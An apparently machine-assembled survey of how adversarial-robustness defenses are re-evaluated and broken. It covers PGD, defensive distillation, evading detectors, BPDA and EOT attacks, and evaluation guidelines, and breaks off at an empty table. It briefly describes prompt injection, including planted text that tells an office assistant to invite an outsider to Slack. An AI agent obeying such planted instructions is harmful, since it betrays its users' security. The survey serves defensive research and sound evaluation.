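# Re-evaluating published robustness claims: why earlier tests are re-run and what a sound test requires

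## What a robustness claim says and how it is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct or permitted outputs when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers have proposed many defenses, from special training methods to filters that clean an input before the model reads it. A paper on a new defense normally reports a number for how well the defended model performed against a set of attacks, and that number is its robustness claim. Other researchers often test the defense again with repaired code or a stronger attack, and the number drops. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) judged that most proposed defenses had soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. They estimated that there was about one re-evaluation paper for every ten defense papers.

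### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Much of this work concerns image classifiers, networks that take an image's pixel values and return a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make such a network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. The best-known illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). A network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change that no viewer would notice. Each pixel value moved by only 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

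Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why such small changes matter. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the sum by ε × m × n. When n is large, this increase can be large even if ε is tiny. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Shifting each input by 8/255 in this way raises the sum by about 96m. Real networks are not linear, but on this account they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur.

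Language models have a related weakness, which takes two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for causing harm. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions for the model in material it reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give an example in which planted text, disguised as an access policy, told an office assistant to invite an outsider to the company's Slack workspace before going on with the user's task. They treat both forms as instances of a problem that researchers had already studied on images for a decade.

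### The threat model

No classifier is robust against an attacker who may do anything, since that attacker could replace a photo of a panda with one of a gibbon. A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues consider the threat model part of the defense, because without one the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

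An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. Sometimes only one type of error helps the attacker, as when a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless.

For images, a perturbation bound, written ε, usually limits the attacker by capping the size of the difference between the altered image and the original, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel as long as no value moves by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, which permits a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, so an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 8/255 allows each value to move by up to eight of the original levels.

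*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, set the ℓ∞ bound at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. These bounds are still in use. *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, uses 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard at the same bound of 8/255.

The bound is meant to ensure that the correct answer stays the same. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) points out that with ε = 0.5 an attacker could turn any image into a uniform grey square, and the classifier can't be blamed for mislabeling that. A small ε is less realistic, since few real attackers would limit themselves to invisible changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that such threat models are "highly limited", but argue that the limits are precise enough to test and that a model that fails under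 tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

Text has no equally natural ε, so language-model tests more often limit where the attacker may write. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, their attacker could add text to the data the model was processing but could not change the user's instruction.

A robustness claim also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can compute how any change in the input affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. For language models, Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see the model's scores for each possible word from those who see only the finished text.

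Most researchers in the field assume an attacker who knows more than a real one might, following a principle from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain safe even if the enemy captures a full description of it, so that only the key needs to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to defenses, which should hold even when the attacker knows their design. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet this standard, provided the attacker knows how the system draws them. A fixed random vector added to every output fails because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Evaluators apply the principle by running an adaptive attack, which they design against a particular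 defense using knowledge of how it works. Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker ample computing power, since they want to learn whether a defense works rather than how long it takes to break.

### Projected gradient descent

Inside a threat model, finding an adversarial example becomes a search problem. The standard method for images is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of both their attack and their defense. It repeats one update:

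xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) ]

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that rises as the model becomes less confident in the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. Computing it directly requires white-box access. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so each value moves up or down by the same amount α, the step size.

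The symbol Π stands for the projection, which replaces the new image after each step with the nearest permitted one. A permitted image lies within ε of the original image x and has pixel values in the valid range. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each pixel value separately. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100, the bound is 8 levels and the step is 3. Three upward steps would bring the pixel to 109, and the projection sets it back to 108. A program that mistakenly clipped around the previous step's image instead of the original would let the image drift further with each step, until it was far outside the bound.

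The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image. PGD usually takes many smaller steps, often from a random starting point within the bound, and evaluators can restart it from other points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out rare inputs with a far higher loss. The experiment also does not cover gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradients useless to an attacker but the adversarial examples remain.

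Their defense, adversarial training, uses the same search during training. At every stage, the trainer runs PGD against the current model and updates it to label the resulting images correctly.

### Robust accuracy and what a failed attack leaves open

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict definition of Croce and colleagues, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. Robust accuracy is hard to measure exactly because there are too many permitted changes to check. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could change only by a whole number of levels from −8 to +8, the number of permitted images would have about 3,780 digits. For general networks, no known shortcut gives the exact answer with a practical amount of computation.

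Evaluators run an attack and count the inputs on which it fails. If the attack succeeds, it produces a permitted image that the model gets wrong, which proves that the model is not robust on that input. If it fails, there may be no such image, or the attack may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Any later attack that stays within the threat model and finds new failures lowers the published figure. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. A good score alone does not show whether a model is robust or obscure.

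RobustBench's leaderboard has examples of such revisions. It scores CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lists any lower figure that another attack has produced. One defense added a new component to an existing robust network and scored 71.28%, nearly five points above the original network's 66.56%. Its score fell to 64.20% when evaluators tested it on adversarial images crafted against the original network. A more recent entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28%, compared with 73.71% for the model it modifies. An attack that accounted for the added operation when computing gradients lowered that score to 73.10%. In both cases the entire apparent improvement disappeared. Adversarial training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and the leaderboard lists their method at 44.04%.

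An ordinary undefended network on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The model with 73.71% robust accuracy has a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It dates from 2024 and still held first place in the ranking that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports.

Certified methods prove mathematically that no permitted change to a given input will alter the model's answer. The share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. For one small network on the leaderboard, the lower bound is 32.24% and the upper bound is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. This certainty comes with low clean accuracy, only 44.73% for this network. According to Croce and colleagues, the proven bound is often far too low to be informative for models trained without certification,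 so their leaderboard relies on attacks.

### Attack success rate

Many papers report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, define the attack success rate at a bound ε as the share of all test inputs for which the attack found an adversarial example no further than ε from the original. Robust accuracy is one minus this rate, and at ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy. For language models, the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output they want. As with image models, a failed attempt does not prove that other attacks would fail, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve.

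Comparing attack success rates can mislead when they are computed over different sets of images. Carlini found an example in DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses. Against one defense, DEEPSEC reported a 39% success rate for an attack called LLC and only 16.3% for ILLC, a stronger version. The LLC rate was computed over the 134 of 1,000 test images on which LLC had already fooled an undefended model, while the ILLC rate was computed over all 1,000. ILLC had actually fooled the defended model on about three times as many images as LLC.

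### Several attacks on the same inputs

One attack may succeed where another fails, so evaluators usually run more than one. The robustness they report depends on how they combine the results. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, a model gets 900 right without an attack. It still gets 620 right under attack A and 540 under attack B.

| | Correct under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
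| Correct under A | 480 | 140 | 620 |
| Wrong under A | 60 | 320 | 380 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

A paper that reports only the stronger attack, B, would give a robust accuracy of 54%. But A succeeds on 60 of the 540 images that survive B, and an attacker who can run both will use whichever works on each image. Only 480 images survive both attacks, so robust accuracy is at most 48%. The attack success rate is 52% over all 1,000 images, or about 47% excluding the 100 that the model got wrong before any attack.

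Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, named this procedure attack bundling and showed how misleading it can be to report only the best single attack. If each of n attacks succeeds on exactly one of n inputs, and no two succeed on the same one, the best single attack has a success rate of 1/n, which is close to zero when n is large, while the bundle succeeds on every input. Real results are seldom so extreme, and Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the bundle's success rate. They still recommend the per-input count because it can only tighten the bound.

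Averaging over attacks can't be justified in this way. In the example, it would give 58%, the result for an attacker who picks A or B with equal probability and never tries the other. DEEPSEC averaged over attacks, and Carlini objected that this led it to rank one defense first on CIFAR-10 even though direct attacks had already shown that defense to be weaker than adversarial training.

Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks before committing to one. A service that bans suspicious accounts might prevent this, but an attacker with white-box access can test attacks on a private copy, as Goodfellow notes.

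### Errors in both directions

A weak or faulty attack makes a defense look stronger than it is. Carlini reran the fast gradient sign method on one of DEEPSEC's models and reached a success rate of 66%, where the platform had reported 30.4%. The two tests differed only in the attack code.

The opposite error makes a defense look weaker than it is. It occurs when an attack exceeds the stated bound, either because of a bug or because the evaluator chose a larger ε than the defense was built for. DEEPSEC tested CIFAR-10 defenses at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual value. Carlini and colleagues argue that results from outside the threat model can be useful research but do not break the defense, since no robustness was claimed there. With language models, a similar error can come from the judge, the model or rule that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack.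 A lenient judge may count a vague or useless answer as harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

A falsely reported attack success on an image is fairly easy to expose if the evaluator has saved the altered image. Anyone can subtract the original, check the largest difference and run the model again. A failed attack leaves no comparable evidence, and people usually learn that it was too weak only when somebody builds a better one.

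## 2016–2018: the first re-evaluations and gradient masking

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was one of the earliest defenses that appeared to give near-complete protection and was later broken. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels at a time until the network gives a chosen wrong label. The defense cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the gradients that guide the attack by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which Papernot and colleagues took as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to small changes. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the defense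 also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

The defense works on a classifier's last layer, which turns a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities. This layer uses the softmax function, here with an extra constant T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The symbol zᵢ is the logit for class i. Ordinary networks use T = 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when the network is put into use.

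Because training divides the logits by 100, the second network learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the division is removed after training, the softmax saturates. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 in an ordinary two-class network, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7%. If the lead grows to 500, that probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), so it also becomes zero, and the attack has no gradient to follow. But dividing every logit by the same constant never changes which one is largest, so the saturation does not increase how much an input must change to be misclassified.

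Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and simplifying how pixels are chosen. On a distilled network, the repaired attack produced the target label for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner note that the comparison isn't quite fair because they had adjusted the attack to distilled networks.

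A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a stronger attack that avoids the softmax altogether. It searches for the altered image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z gives the logits and t is the label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's logit overtakes all the others, and κ sets how large a lead the attack aims for. The constant c balances the two terms.

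This attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image. Because the search sets no fixed bound on distance, the distances are more informative than the success rate. For a randomly chosen target label, the average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.76 on ordinary networks to 2.2 on distilled ones for MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR-10. Distillation therefore had some effect, but a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than 3 on a 0–255 scale.

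Raising the temperature had also seemed to strengthen the defense. The old attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With their own attack, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance needed to cause a misclassification.

### Gradient masking and transfer

Some months earlier, Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and others had named this kind of failure gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) and shown a way around it. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the defended one, builds adversarial examples on the substitute, and submits them to the defended model. Many of them work there too, a property called transfer, which allowed the attack to evade distillation.

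Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation with examples they built on an undefended network. They raised κ, the attack's confidence parameter, to 40 to produce images that the undefended network misclassified with high confidence, and all of these images also fooled the distilled network. A κ of 20 was enough for transfer between two undefended networks. *Decision-based* attacks use only the model's final label and need no gradients, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that one also broke distillation. Transfer remains a practical threat. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues misled commercial vision-language models with images made by running plain PGD on public models.

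In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged that attackers could now evade their original method and named gradient masking as a cause. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. Attacks through substitute models did about as well against the variant as direct attacks, which suggested less masking. Papernot and McDaniel tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary.

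### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to tell altered images from natural ones. Another three used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a mixture of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Two compared the statistics of natural and altered images. One blurred the image before classifying it. The last ran the network many times with random neurons switched off (dropout) and flagged images on which the answers disagreed.

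Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers had reported when Carlini and Wagner's attack replaced the older ones, even though the attacker did not know that a detector was present. One detector that read the network's inner layers had caught 99% of images from the older attacks. Against the new attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% while also flagging 28% of natural images.

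An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool it and the classifier with the same image. Carlini and Wagner reduced this to the ordinary problem by joining the two models into one function G, with the N real classes and an extra class for "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_F gives the classifier's logits, and Z_D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. If an image's largest ordinary logit is 10, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 15, so G picks it, while a score of −0.5 gives it 5, so G keeps the ordinary label. When G assigns an image to the attacker's chosen real class, the classifier also gives it that class and the detector does not flag it, so the attacker can run the usual search on G. Against one of the second-network detectors, this worked every time on MNIST,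 and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. Principal component analysis separated natural from adversarial digits on MNIST only because the border pixels of natural digits are nearly always exactly zero and the attacks had changed them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. Another detector estimated how typical an image's inner representation was for its class. On MNIST, it raised the distance between original and adversarial images from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing the changes. It was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals.

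Carlini and Wagner called the dropout detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". It still caught 60% of the adversarial images produced by attacking a version of G, because its uncertainty score came from the softmax probabilities and gave the search poor gradients. They then sampled several fixed networks, each with different neurons switched off, and minimized the sum of the networks' losses, which fooled the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this attack needed about five times the usual distance, though the changes were still invisible.

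They advised researchers to use the strongest known attack, attack the detector as well as the classifier, report false alarms and test on more than MNIST. They also asked for source code, which researchers had not released for seven of the ten defenses, even on request. Practice improved slowly. According to *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), the share of defenses evaluated with adaptive attacks was close to zero in 2017 and one third in 2018.

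### Nine defenses from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) extended re-evaluation from individual defenses to a year of defense papers at one conference. They counted 13 defense papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked each of the nine under the threat model stated in its paper. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defense's design. The attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

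| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, rounds, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
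| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% (later corrected) |
| Randomization | Resizes and pads the image at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the image for a similar one from a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
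| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples made on another network | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Only the last two papers' claims held up, and both defenses are forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues was the one substantial success. Cascade adversarial training had claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual bound, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. Its claim held up because the original paper had used a strong attack and reported a low number.

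Gradients are shattered when a defense contains a step that has no derivative or a misleading one, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, so that a gradient computed for one draw is wrong for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients appear when a defense runs a long chain of computations before classifying. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of all these problems:

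- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack can do anything the single step can, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no bound fails on some images, although it should succeed on all of them.
- Random sampling inside the bound, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
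- A larger bound does not raise the success rate.

The original papers contained some of these signs. Defense-GAN's strongest model misclassified fewer than 5% of images under an unbounded attack, and the paper reported this as robustness. The list doesn't cover every case of masking, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, so a defense can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. The 2019 guidelines built on these checks.

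### Rounding and BPDA

A defense that rounds pixel values shows how a gradient can shatter and how an attacker can restore it. Suppose the defense rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 32 and passes the result to a classifier with loss L. Call the rounding function g. By the chain rule, the gradient for each pixel is

∇ₓ L(g(x), y) = g′(x) · ∇L(z, y), evaluated at z = g(x)

The graph of g is a staircase. Its slope g′ is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, so the whole product is zero almost everywhere. PGD takes the sign of zero, which is zero, so the image never changes.

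The adversarial examples still exist. Pixel values of 110 and 111 both round to 96, but 114 rounds to 128. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can therefore shift the value the classifier receives by 32. About half of all pixel values are close enough to a rounding threshold for this to work.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) restores a direction by using the fact that rounding changes an image only moderately, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns x unchanged has a slope of 1. Putting 1 in place of g′ gives

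∇ₓ L(g(x), y) ≈ ∇L(z, y), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. If the gradient for a pixel at 110 is positive, two steps of 2 levels take it to 114. The next forward pass rounds it to 128, and the attack computes its next gradient there. The approximation is crude, since a pixel at 98 can't move far enough to round to a different value, yet the attack still adjusts it in the same way. These errors mostly add steps to the attack.

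Athalye and colleagues used this identity substitute to attack rounding and JPEG compression, two of the five input transformations that an ICLR paper had studied. That paper had reported over 60% accuracy for its best transformations. Accuracy fell to 0% under the new attack, and the model gave every image the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

The general form of BPDA works on any layer fⁱ of a network. The attacker finds a smooth function g ≈ fⁱ, then uses fⁱ in the forward pass and g only in the backward pass, when computing gradients. When Athalye and colleagues instead used g in both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

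The identity function could not substitute for thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. Accuracy at the usual bound of 0.031 (about 8/255) fell from the 50% in the original paper to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from the reported 80% to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The combination did worse because the defenders had trained the model on examples from a weak attack. Their own results had included a sign of this weakness, since a black-box attack had cut accuracy to 67% while their white-box attack had left it at 80%.

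### Randomness and EOT

An attacker facing a randomized defense does not know which random draw the defender will use. One of the ICLR defenses resized each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame. That gives 12,528 possible patterns, and a perturbation that works for one may fail for another.

The attacker's real goal is an image that fools the model on average over the patterns. If t stands for a random transformation, this means raising the expected loss E[L(t(x), y)]. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

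∇ₓ E[ L(t(x), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(t(x), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x), y)

where t₁ to tₖ are k fresh random draws at each step. This is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and others had developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The summed losses that beat the dropout detector rest on the same idea, although there Carlini and Wagner sampled networks instead of transformations.

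The defenders had tested an attack on a small fixed set of patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT avoids this problem by estimating the average over all the patterns from a modest random sample at each step. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

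Two of the input transformations were both random and non-differentiable. One rebuilt the image from random pieces, and the other from a random subset of its pixels. Athalye and colleagues attacked both by using EOT to average gradients over random draws and BPDA to approximate the gradient of the rebuilding step.

### Long computations

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both clean an image with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, before classifying it. The cleaning takes many steps, and the chain rule multiplies one factor per step to compute the gradient an attacker would follow. The result can be too small or too large to use. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷. The PixelDefend paper had ruled out an attack through the whole process for this reason and because of the computation it would take.

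Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which avoids computing gradients through the defence's cleaning loop. They ran the cleaning forwards as usual but treated it as the identity when computing gradients. PixelDefend's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 46% to 9%, and adding it to an adversarially trained network brought no further robustness.

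Another way to attack a defense that cleans its input is to search only among images that the cleaning should leave unchanged. If g is the cleaning step, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Searching over z then requires no gradient through g. For Defense-GAN, h is the generative model itself. This attack found adversarial digits every time, at an average distance about 1.4 times that for an undefended network. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have passed these digits unchanged to the classifier. The actual defense finds its replacement image by an imprecise search, which altered the digits enough to make the attack fail. Against the actual defense, BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images. Defense-GAN's remaining robustness thus came from the imprecision of its search, and may not withstand a better attack.

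### Replies and a correction

Athalye posted the results online three days after the conference announced the papers it had selected. An article on Zeus News reported "some academic back-and-forth" over the details but little dispute about the main message. Athalye and colleagues include comments from two of the defense teams. The team that proposed the input transformations thought their method might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it rebuilt images, which is a narrower claim than white-box robustness. The local intrinsic dimensionality team said they had never intended it as a defense, although their paper had argued that attackers would struggle to evade it. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without targeting the detector, which classified 97% of their high-confidence adversarial examples as natural, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

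The most consequential reply showed that the re-evaluation of stochastic activation pruning had itself been wrong. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon, who had co-developed the defense, and Carlini (2020) traced the error to Carlini's reimplementation of it. The defense keeps large activations with a higher probability than small ones, and its paper specified averaging the output over several random runs. Carlini's code left out the averaging. To reach the published clean accuracy of about 83% without it, he had doubled the number of neurons sampled in each layer, which made the pruning much too mild.

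With the averaging restored, the original attack no longer worked. Even after 10,000 steps, it made the network predict the chosen label on fewer than half of the images. Examples made on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, and a higher success rate for transferred examples than for a direct attack is one of the warning signs of masking. Dhillon and Carlini therefore applied BPDA, keeping the pruning in the forward pass but leaving it out when computing gradients, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

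The verdict on the defense stayed the same, but the published evidence for that verdict had been invalid for two years. Dhillon and Carlini write that the need for a different setting should have revealed the mistake, and that they found it only because both teams had released their code. They also warn that BPDA uses an incorrect gradient by design, and that careless use often weakens an attack. This problem came up again in the later dispute over a defense called Sabre.

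## 2019–2020: written guidelines and standard attacks

By 2019 so many published defenses had failed that researchers looked for ways to catch bad tests before publication. Some wrote advice on how to attack one's own defense. Others built a fixed set of attacks that anyone could run without adjustment. Researchers disagreed over how much they could learn from a test not designed for the particular defense.

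### The reasons behind the 2019 checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* had nine authors, including builders of defenses, such as Papernot and Mądry, and researchers who had broken them, such as Carlini and Athalye. They put each check on their list because it would have exposed the flaw in several earlier evaluations. They warned readers not to follow the list mechanically, because a worthless defense could pass every check, and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not meet all of them.

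Several checks in the guidelines build on the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018 and add ways to find the cause. If a many-step attack does worse than the one-step fast gradient sign method, the evaluator can plot the loss after each step for a single image. If the loss does not rise steadily, a smaller step may be needed. Carlini and colleagues also advise against relying on the one-step method alone. Goodfellow and colleagues designed it to illustrate their linear explanation of adversarial examples, and a network can learn to resist it through a weak form of adversarial training. This training can distort the gradient just around each image, so that a single step misses adversarial examples that remain close by.

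An unbounded attack should always succeed, because it can replace the image with a real image of something else. The useful measure is therefore how much the attack had to change each image. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label is less than 9, so any claim that a defense forces attacks to make a median ℓ2 change of 9 or more must be false.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend at least one gradient-free attack, which uses only the model's outputs and should do worse than an attack with gradients. They compare the two image by image, because similar average success rates can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. Those images are strong evidence of gradient masking. Some gradient-free attacks use the model's confidence scores, and a defense can block them by rounding the scores, so the guidelines also include an attack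 that uses only the final label. Randomized models often defeated the gradient-free attacks of the time, so an attack's failure against such a model was hard to interpret.

A defense usually combines several changes to a network, some meant to add robustness and others to repair side effects. In another check, the evaluator removes the changes meant to add robustness and attacks what remains. If the model still looks robust, the remaining changes are probably interfering with the attack. Similarly, if a defense uses randomness, the evaluator fixes it to a single value, confirms that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restores the randomness to see whether the success rate falls.

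The last main check is that new papers compare their results with the corrected accuracy of earlier defenses. If a defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, new papers should quote 80%, because "the original result is wrong". Quoting the old figure would make a real improvement to 85% look like a step backwards. Researchers who don't read about later attacks may also build on an idea that others have already broken. Carlini and colleagues note that existing, unmodified attacks broke many new defenses.

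Under the guidelines, an evaluator should also double the number of attack steps and confirm that the success rate stays the same, since few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Defenders should release their code and trained models. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses from the 2018 conference as attacking them.

### Thirteen more defenses

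Researchers took up the advice to use adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all new defense papers included one, up from a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether the newer defenses were stronger. They chose thirteen from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, reported on every one they had selected, and broke or substantially weakened them all. The teams behind twelve of the defenses confirmed the results, and the thirteenth team did not reply.

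Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all thirteen papers included attempts at adaptive attacks, although their own case descriptions identify four that did not. Defenders who tried them often reused an attack that someone else had designed for an earlier defense. Breaking the defenses required no new techniques. The table gives five of the CIFAR-10 results, at bounds that differ between defenses.

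| Defense | What it does | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
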